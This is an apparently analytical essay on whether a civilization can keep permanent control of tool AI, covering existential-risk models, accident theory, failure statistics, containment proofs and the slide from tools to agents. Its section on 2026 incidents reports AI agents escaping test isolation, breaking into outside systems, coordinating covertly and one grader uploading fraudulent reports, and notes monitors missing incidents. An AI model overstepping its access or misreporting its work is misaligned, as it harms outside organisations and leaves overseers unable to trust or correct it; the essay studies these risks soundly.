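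A reader replied to Thorstad that an average risk per century is a confusing way to describe the future. It may be more natural to ask how likely humanity is to survive the next thousand years and, if it does, how likely it is to last a billion. If these chances were 1 percent and 0.01 percent, raising the first to 1.01 percent would add one in 100 million to the chance of lasting a billion years, without anyone having to reduce the risk in distant centuries. Thorstad accepts that a constant risk is a poor approximation if the risk varies a lot between centuries, but he still wants a reason to think that the risk will fall.

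He also concedes that even a one in a million chance of a strong time of perils can make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. As in Weitzman's arithmetic, the most favourable possibility dominates the average over a long enough time. This matters less for the probability of keeping control, because a one in a million chance that the risk will become very low gives only about a one in a million chance of keeping control for a million years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), defends the case for reducing existential risk, which rests on how many people could live good lives in the future, perhaps 10^52. But the number of future people is not evidence that the risk will fall.

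*Extinction risk and longtermism* offers two replies that concern AI directly. One is that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence at most once: either superintelligence is impossible, or humanity survives its arrival, or humanity doesn't. That is a reasonable way to think about extinction from the first superintelligent system, and it resembles being unsure whether the risk is 1 percent or one in a million. It is less conclusive about control of tools, because a civilization that safely switches on its first superintelligent tool must still go the next 10,000 centuries without turning it into an agent.

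The other reply is that a benign superintelligence with no rivals might neutralise all the other existential risks. This is probably the strongest argument that existential risk will fall to almost nothing. But if such a system made the important decisions and biological beings couldn't remove it, they would already have lost control. Humanity could reach Ord's existential security by giving up the control that the tool-keepers want to preserve. Anyone who wants biological control to last has to explain how the risk could fall that far without handing control to an AI, which is harder than defending a time of perils in general.

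### Does wealth buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to meet Thorstad's demand for a reason. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the technology level A sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of this and sacrifice the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The risk at any time is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

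where δ̄, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk and greater sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could always reduce its risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

A planner then chooses x to best balance consumption and safety. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts new technologies despite their risks. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have a better future to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

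Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially and its sum over time is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls like 1/t, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, and assume 2 percent growth per year and a present risk of about 0.1 percent per year. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe.

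Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for treating consumption, rather than technology, as the source of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model avoids this criticism, and it does let technology raise the risk directly. But it still assumes that safety spending can outpace the danger indefinitely. Nobody knows whether spending on supervision can do that when AI systems keep getting smarter.

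The model also depends on enormous growth. With its numbers, the risk eventually falls by about 0.4 percent per year while technology grows by 2 percent, so each tenfold cut in risk requires a 100,000-fold improvement in technology. The risk would take about 2,000 years to fall from its peak of just under 0.2 percent per year to 7 in 100,000 per century. By then people could consume roughly 10^17 times as much as when the risk peaked. If technology stopped improving sooner, the risk would stop falling too. For the total risk over all time to be finite with these numbers, technology would have to improve faster than the fifth power of time forever, though its growth wouldn't have to stay exponential.

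Even a society that became that rich might not spend its money on biological control. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model wants to avoid extinction and similar disasters, and an AI guardian might be the cheapest way to do so. They also stress that their results assume good policy, which real governments may not provide. Their model gives a serious reason to expect existential risk to fall for a while, but a much weaker reason to expect the risk of losing control to fall low enough for control to last a million years.

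### What stopping would and would not remove

If advancing technology causes the risk, a civilization might try to escape it by stopping its advance. Whether this works depends on how much of the risk builds up over time (state risk) and how much comes with each advance (step risk). Gan credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step risk "transition risk".

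A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the model, imagined growth halting for a thousand years. In the model, the risk at any given time would stay constant, so the total would keep accumulating. The commenter intuitively expected the risk to drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. That is right about step risk, but state risk would remain because the world would still have its nuclear weapons.

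For a civilization with tool AI, stopping further progress would remove the danger of switching on a more powerful system whose behaviour nobody has seen, or of discovering something that makes agents much easier to build. But the existing tools could still fail, and people could still give them permission to act. The controllers could also decide they no longer want control, or a faction could misuse existing designs.

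In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they acknowledge that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments. But if there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is still positive, because stagnation leaves that risk in place forever.

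That conclusion assumes an unlimited horizon, and a civilization with a shorter one might reasonably choose differently. Suppose its state risk is 0.01 percent per century, and that 20 more advances, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster, would quickly reduce that risk to one in a million per century. If it stops now, its chance of keeping control is 99 percent for 10,000 years but only 37 percent for a million. If it goes ahead, its chance is 82 percent for 10,000 years and 81 percent for a million. Stopping is better only for horizons shorter than about 200,000 years.

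Step risk also ends if there are only so many dangerous things to discover, so its total is finite in that case. State risk has no such end, so it will probably be the larger problem over millions of years.

A civilization could perhaps reduce its state risk by freezing the power of its AI while continuing to study how to control it. In Gan's model of an AI company, each fixed addition to safety knowledge halves the risk from a given system. In his main scenario, one halving would take 2.9 months if the company put all its computing power into safety research. He emphasises that nobody has measured how productive such research is.

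Over the long run, whether the risk keeps halving matters more than the first few halvings. If it halved at any steady pace, its sum over all time would be finite, and control could last forever. If each halving took twice as long as the one before, the risk would fall roughly like 1/t. The civilization would certainly lose control eventually, but starting from 1 percent per century, it would still have about an 88 percent chance of lasting a million years. If research reached a point where more knowledge could not lower the risk any further, the civilization would again face a constant risk.

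## Accidents, and how low an accident rate can be shown to be

Even after a civilization stops building more powerful AI, the machines it already has can fail. An accident here means a loss of control that nobody wanted. A tool can cause one without having any goals or means of escape, because people act on its mistaken output.

Suppose the species that found the comet asks its machine for a cheaper way to run the power grids on its planet and moons. The machine designs a controller that beats the old one on every test, so crews install it everywhere. But the reviewers missed a flaw that, under a rare pattern of demand, makes the controller stop waiting for operators, act on its own forecasts and override any attempt to intervene. The power supply then depends on an agent that nobody can switch off, even though the machine that designed it only answered a question.

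A misread instruction might look more harmless. The assembly wants a better rota for the officials, but it asks for a way to make sure that no request waits too long for approval. The machine writes software that approves any request left unanswered for a day. Nobody notices for 400 years, because the officials always answer in time. Then an epidemic keeps them at home for a week, and the software approves every request that has waited a day.

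Safeguards can also fail unnoticed because people rarely use them. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two valves that had to be open for the emergency water pumps to work were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to find out. Another valve had stuck open, but a lamp in the control room suggested it was shut, because the lamp showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. About half the core melted. An off switch that nobody has used for 2,000 years could also have failed without anyone noticing.

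### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) with Three Mile Island, and argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures interact in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each failure leads to the next so fast that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are very rare, because the system's structure produces them.

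Adding safeguards doesn't always help, since every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Engineers at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added zirconium plates as a safety measure, but in 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also thought that no management style suits these systems, because handling their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling needs strict central orders.

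A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin was more optimistic. From the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with remarkably few disasters, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Crews trained constantly and checked one another's work. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank, which partially answers Perrow's dilemma. These organisations also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. When a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, commanders diverted the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day they commended him at a ceremony.

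Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the good safety record had led him to expect. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway, believing that war had begun. An officer drove out and stopped them. Sagan also found that organisations often hid such events or explained them away, so they learned less than the Berkeley group would have hoped.

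On the question of lasting control, the two theories conflict less than they seem to. Perrow's argument supports the premise that the risk never reaches zero. The Berkeley research shows that good organisations can greatly reduce it, but the evidence covers only decades and comes from organisations that could recognise failure, such as a plane crash on a carrier. An assembly may be unable to tell when its machine's advice has become subtly bad.

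Tool AI has one advantage in Perrow's scheme. He classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely harms another before anyone can react. A machine that waits for people to approve its plans is also loosely coupled. The assembly spent two years arguing about the comet, which gave it time to ask for another plan and check the orbit. Tool AI loses this advantage if approval becomes automatic.

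### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of containment failures. The systems were agents, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about tool AI, but they show how safeguards around capable AI fail in practice.

In July, Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, in runs that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

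All seven runs were cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, tending to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to evade oversight, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It doesn't regard the behaviour as a new kind of misalignment.

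One model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also admits that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its testing before release. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

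A working barrier between the exercises and the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but testers sometimes give a model internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers had given it such access.

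OpenAI's largest incident looks more like one of Perrow's accidents. In July, during internal security tests, its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately but shared discoveries and divided up the work. One team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't recognize its significance, and the tests resumed after some repairs. An alert exposed the activity on July 19. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it has since strengthened isolation and monitoring.

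OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed in September with six reports. By mid-October the total had reached 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of these incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't find or disclose them until months later. In the most recent, on October 6, an AI system that OpenAI uses to grade other systems tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps a wider list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases from various sources in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived people.

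### From near misses to a rate

None of these incidents ended in a permanent loss of control, so they are near misses at most. To get from near misses to the risk that matters for the long run, you have to multiply:

rate of permanent loss = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes permanent

The disclosures give some evidence about the rate of near misses. Suppose a civilization has 20 a year. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it must keep the chance that a near miss turns into a permanent loss to no more than about one in 29 million. We can't tell from the incidents of 2026 whether the real chance is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

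Nuclear regulators face the same problem and have partly solved it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes events at real plants, such as a pump that failed to start, and calculates how likely each was to end in core damage. It can do this because engineers know which other safeguards would have had to fail and roughly how often each fails. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI breaking into a company's servers could lead to permanent loss of control over an AI.

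Even the rate of near misses is hard to estimate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, but four in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. Both figures are correct, but the larger collection includes many runs in which nothing of the kind could have happened, which makes the models look safer. Both counts also leave out any incidents the searches missed.

A fall in near misses can also mislead. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, the company took its improving personal injury record as a sign that its plants were safe, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a civilization might eliminate small, careless escapes without affecting the causes of a large one. Reports might also fall because its members have stopped looking, or because its machines have become better at hiding what they do.

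Near misses are much more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating an accident rate. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents afterwards and found that a new type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation, so the same mistake would have caused both the model and its safeguard to fail.

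### Engineering standards and the limits of testing

Engineers in other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Engels and colleagues cite a US limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. A reactor running at that limit would have about a 1 percent chance of core damage over a century. The limit is roughly 140 times the accident rate that would give an even chance of keeping control of AI for a million years.

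Actual reactors have had accidents more often than the limit allows. The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, that is one core-damage accident in about 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 percent per century for each reactor. Many of these reactors were old designs outside the American rules, so the comparison doesn't show that the limit is unachievable. People can recover from core damage, so a limit suitable for reactors would be far too loose for a permanent loss of control.

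Aviation comes closer. Regulators want an airliner's flight-control system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. A system that met this standard and ran continuously for a century would have about a 0.09 percent chance of such a failure, which is still about 13 times the million-year threshold.

A civilization also has to know that it has met its target. Suppose it watches its AI for n centuries and nothing goes wrong. If the true risk were p per century, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make the record less than 5 percent likely. Setting

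(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and using the shortcut for small risks gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n.

To bring this bound down to 7 in 100,000 per century, the civilization would need about 43,000 centuries, or 4.3 million years, without a failure. It would have to keep control for more than four million years to show that its chance of keeping control for one million was at least even. To confirm a risk of one in a million per century, which gives a 99 percent chance of keeping control for a million years, it would need 300 million years without a failure.

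The comet-watchers have succeeded for 3,000 centuries, which puts the upper bound on their risk of failure at 0.1 percent per century. At that rate, their chance of lasting another million years would be 1 in 22,000. Their actual risk could be far lower, but their record alone isn't enough to show that.

Running 43,000 copies of an AI at once could collect 43,000 centuries of experience in one century. This kind of testing works for light bulbs, but copies of one AI can all fail together, so they aren't fully separate trials. A century of testing also can't reveal dangers that take a thousand years to develop, such as the slow disappearance of people able to check the AI's answers.

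A large number of runs can also create false confidence. If 481 million runs in a year produce no permanent loss, the upper bound on the chance of one is about one in 160 million per run. But if a civilization keeps making 481 million runs a year, that bound still allows up to about three permanent losses a year on average, because the risk per run is multiplied by as many runs as were used to estimate it.

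The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied this problem for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Testing a flight-control program for a billion hours takes over 100,000 years. They also calculated that if someone has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, and it runs for a time t without failing, they should give it about an even chance of running for a further t. On the same reasoning, its chance of lasting a further time s is t/(t + s). That would give the comet-watchers a 23 percent chance of another million years without a failure. To reach 99 percent, they would need a clean record of 99 million years.

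Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as a good development process or a successful earlier version, could fill the gap. They thought it could add some confidence, but nowhere near enough to show that software fails only once in a billion hours. They concluded that designers shouldn't build systems whose safety depends on software being that reliable. A civilization that wants to keep powerful AI for a million years can follow this advice only if something other than the software limits the damage.

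An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In 2026 the opposite happened when Claude models treated the real internet as part of a test. In both cases, behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, so a thousand successful tests may be much weaker evidence than a thousand trials in the formula.

A record without accidents is still some evidence of safety. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable for one model over a short period, because weeks of public use reveal a good deal about what a model can do. But they provide almost no evidence about risks of one in 10,000 per century.

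### When the safety argument is wrong

If observation can't show that a risk is low enough, a civilization has to rely on an argument. Reactor engineers already do this. They list the ways a core could melt, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the numbers. A similar argument for AI might put the chance of losing control at one in a million per century.

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg explain what is wrong with taking such a number at face value in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then the probability anyone should actually use is

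P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

When the calculated risk is tiny, the risk from a mistake in the calculation can easily be larger. The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists argued that the chance was minute, but the chance of a mistake in the theory, model or arithmetic behind such an argument is much larger. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take no significant part in the reaction.

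Suppose a civilization has an argument that its risk is one in a million per century, and is 99 percent sure the argument is right. If the argument is wrong, the risk is 1 percent per century. The overall risk for the coming century is then about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong.

As with any uncertain rate, the chance of keeping control for a million years depends on whether the uncertainty persists. If the civilization keeps the same design and relies on the same argument throughout, its chance is about 98 percent. If it adopted a new design every century, each with a new argument that had its own 1 percent chance of being wrong, its chance would be 36 percent.

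The possibility of a flaw in a safety argument limits how confident anyone can be, but that risk compounds only if new arguments keep replacing old ones. This is a good reason to change powerful AI as rarely as possible. It also suggests that a civilization should keep re-examining the argument it relies on, since finding a flaw in the first few centuries would probably leave time to fix it.

A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research and development was very low. The case relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and the summary counted one missing answer as a no. METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the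 model's release. The probability of disaster given a flawed argument therefore need not be high. But the reviewers could compare this argument with outside evidence because it was about one existing model. They would have far fewer chances to do that with an argument about the next million years.

### Perpetual motion and proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks no argument could ever be good enough. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) concludes that the best we can hope for is safer AI, never completely safe AI. He thinks that isn't sufficient for risks to humanity's existence, since "there is no such thing as partial safety".

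In interviews he compares permanent safety to perpetual motion. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down one of these interviews into its premises. By their reconstruction, he argues that guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it learns, rewrites itself and deals with malicious people. Another premise is that a single catastrophic failure would leave no second chance.

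The comparison goes too far. The laws of thermodynamics rule out a perpetual motion machine, but no similar law means that every program must eventually escape control. Most bugs don't threaten control. A civilization that keeps inspecting its machines and replacing worn parts is constantly putting in effort, while a perpetual motion machine is supposed to run without any input. And partial safety is very valuable if the remaining risk is small enough.

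There are also mathematical arguments. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, summarises a proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose you had a checker that could examine any program and always tell you correctly whether it would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, and add an instruction at the end that harms people.
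3. The new program does harm exactly when the original one finishes.
4. Your checker could therefore tell you whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

So no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every other question about a program's behaviour. As Yampolskiy explains, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour.

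These proofs show that no method works for every program, but some programs are still predictable. For example, a program might read a question, calculate for at most an hour and print no more than 1,000 pages. You know it will finish because a timer stops it. Engineers also don't have to judge every possible program. They can require a proof of safety with each design and reject any design without one. They will turn down some safe designs this way, but they can avoid accepting a dangerous one as long as the proof covers the right property.

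Yampolskiy largely accepts this distinction. He analyses only superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he considers the worst case. He grants that people can fully verify and control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that controlling deterministic systems is much easier and solvable in theory. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a 2024 remark in which he introduces the comparison with perpetual motion by saying "We don't have static software." A civilization that keeps its AI as a tool could choose to keep its software static.

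Engineers have proved that some practical programs meet their specifications. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Several researchers want to extend this approach to AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. A powerful AI could search for the proof, and a much simpler program that people understand could check it, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three parts that this approach needs: a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI will satisfy that statement in the model.

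Haider raises a further obstacle for machines that design their own successors. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, so a machine has trouble showing that a more powerful successor will always reason correctly. This is a serious problem for AI that keeps upgrading itself, but it matters less for tool-keepers who want to establish one limited fact about a fixed design, such as that it can send information only through a printer.

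Proof is most promising for limited facts of this sort. A civilization could perhaps prove that its machine has no way to run a factory or copy itself, but proving that the machine's advice is good is much harder. In the story of the power grids, the machine stayed within all its permissions, and the danger came from a design that people chose to build. They could also demand a proof that the controller will never cause a loss of control, but that proof would have to describe the operators, the institutions and the rest of the technology. Any mistake in that description would be a flaw in the safety argument that checking the logic wouldn't reveal.

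Experience with verified software supports this worry. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three computer systems whose developers had proved important parts correct. They found 16 bugs, which came from wrong assumptions about parts such as the surrounding software, but no errors in the core procedures that the proofs covered. The proof of seL4 likewise assumes that the processor works as described. A civilization would have to replace its processors many times over a million years, and each replacement could break one of the proof's assumptions.

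So the theorems don't show that accidents must eventually defeat a tool built for verification. Haider's definition of complete control is also stricter than biological control requires, because it includes fully predicting what an AI will do, and nobody would need a tool whose answers they could predict. She advises accepting a small but non-zero error rate and managing it. For a million-year civilization, the hard part is showing that the rate is small enough.

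Yampolskiy also replies that he expects we will eventually have to deal with self-improving superintelligence as technology advances. If he is right, being able to verify a simpler machine hardly helps, because people won't be able to keep using only simpler machines. But this is a prediction about what people will build, which no theorem about programs can settle.

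## Pressure to turn tools into agents

A civilization can lose control of tool AI even if the tool works reliably. Its members may decide that approving every step is too much work, connect the tool to the machinery it advises on, and let it act without approval. Writers on AI have argued since at least 2011 about how strong this temptation is, and AI companies have later provided some evidence.

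### Karnofsky's tool and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected powerful AI to be an agent and wanted to make that agent friendly. His main example was Google Maps, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The program considers several routes, scores them and displays the best one. If you don't like that route, you change the settings or drive another way.

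Karnofsky described tools and agents as both working in two steps. Each first uses the data it has to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then displays a summary of the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so he expected that they could also separate them in a very intelligent system and leave the second step to people.

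He also answered the objection that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Such a person, he argued, would be ignoring ordinary caution and wouldn't bother with theories of friendly AI either, so the world would need security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may well be right, but it means that good design alone can't keep AI a tool, and someone has to enforce those measures for as long as agents are possible.

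In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written for the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without human approval. He argued that people notice the few programs that require their input, but most code acts without it because getting human advice usually takes more effort than it is worth.

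Yudkowsky also thought reporting a plan was much harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Asking only for plans that people can understand also causes problems. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

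In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to think that a tool AI might become an agent. A program that finds plans no human would think of needs a very sophisticated search, and it may also have to plan how to search. That plan could begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. If the program carried out the plan while still working on its answer, it would be behaving as an agent, although nobody had designed it to be one. Bostrom concluded that programmers might do better to build an agent deliberately, since they could then see more easily which criteria determine its output.

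Bostrom's scenario requires the search to have some way of acting. A program that can write only to its own memory might generate such a plan, but it couldn't buy a computer. Strict limits on access therefore protect fairly well against this danger, as long as people don't remove them.

### How a tool becomes an agent

People can turn a tool into an agent with very little work. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed by email a short "master" program that repeatedly asks a tool what to do next and carries out the answer. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, asked whether adding such a program would be trivial, and Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely."

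Imagine that the engineers in a valley have a tool that recommends how far to open the gates of their dam.

1. Each morning an operator types in the river levels, reads the recommendation and sets the gates.
2. After years in which the operator has never disagreed, the engineers send the recommendation straight to the gate motors. The operator gets a button to cancel it.
3. Rain sometimes arrives faster than the operator can react, so the engineers connect the river gauges to the tool and let the system reset the gates every minute.
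4. The engineers stop asking for the best gate setting and ask which action would best keep the valley dry. They also give the system an account for ordering repairs and concrete.

The engineers now have an agent, though nobody has changed the tool. They only added a loop that reads the gauges, gets the best action from the tool, carries it out and repeats. The hard part was predicting what each action would lead to, and the tool already did that. The loop needs only a few lines of code and access to some motors and money. The engineers also had a good reason for every stage, since each one saved work or prevented floods.

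Karnofsky doubted that a loop would always be enough to turn a tool into an agent. He thought a master program that could only send data over the internet might achieve less than a rich and able-bodied human. He also thought that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was right that it was difficult but wrong that it wasn't tempting, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

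A tool might even recommend that its owners turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that the AI is one of its owners' most valuable resources, so a plan that uses their resources well will often turn it into an agent with their goal. The tool could suggest this without wanting anything, as long as it plans well. One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop wouldn't create an agent that never stops. But a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest one that creates such an agent. The owners could ask for plans that create no agents, but they would have to recognise an agent hidden in a complicated design.

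The loop can also form without any direct connection. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen questions whether Google Maps is still a tool. Millions of drivers follow its directions, their phones report the resulting traffic, and Google presumably keeps testing changes that increase use of the service. Drivers can refuse a route, but none of them approves the combined effect on the city. Human control therefore depends on whether Google's staff understand that effect and could reverse it.

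### More useful, or better at learning?

Gwern argues that agents are more useful than tools and that they are better at learning. The first claim is mostly about speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much you can gain by speeding up one part of a process. If human approval takes half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed, and any further gain requires removing the human.

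Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the tool gets faster, so the incentive to skip it grows. If a tool takes nine hours to design a part and an engineer takes one hour to approve it, skipping approval saves only a tenth of the time. Once the tool is 100 times faster, it needs about five and a half minutes, but the engineer still needs an hour. Skipping approval now makes the process about 12 times faster.

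Human approval can also cease to improve the result. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, players in the early 2000s still won games by choosing well among the moves the programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Today the humans mostly prepare openings.

But chess players agree on the goal. The assembly that chose how to deflect the comet had to decide whether to dim a moon's farmland for ten years, and better calculation couldn't settle that. Skipping the debate would also have saved only two of the eighty years available. The pressure is strongest for fast, repeated decisions with a clear measure of success, and weakest for slow decisions about what to value. A civilization could automate many of the fast decisions and keep high-level control, but it would have to keep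 the two kinds of decision separate.

Gwern considers the second claim more important. A system that chooses its actions can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It needs roughly a thousand measurements if the temperatures are random, but ten if it picks each temperature to halve the remaining range. On problems like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

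The Go program AlphaGo shows the same advantage on a larger scale. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it explored positions that no human game contained. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act. That is true if the agent has learned when not to act and only performance matters, but an agent can also do damage that a tool can't.

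Most of Gwern's examples don't require any action in the outside world. AlphaGo's practice moves changed only a simulated board. A program can choose its own training examples, or decide how long to calculate, and still give its answer to a person and leave any action to them. Such a program is a tool in the sense that matters for biological control. Tools are at a disadvantage to agents only where learning requires action outside the computer, as in running a factory or negotiating. But even then, a tool can suggest an experiment for a crew to carry out, which is how Karnofsky proposed to handle data collection. This would be slower, but the delay would matter little to a civilization with a million years and no rivals.

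Karnofsky later moved part of the way towards Gwern's position. He announced a change in his views on AI risk in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives his reasons. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and thought that it might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools. If agents are easier to build, the pressure towards them begins before any tool exists, because the safer product takes more work to build.

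### Why the pressure returns

A civilization that turns down agents in one century has to turn them down again in the next, because the advantage of using them remains and new people are making the decision. If agents can't be removed once they are running, a single decision to allow them is permanent, so people who oppose agents have to prevail every time the choice comes up.

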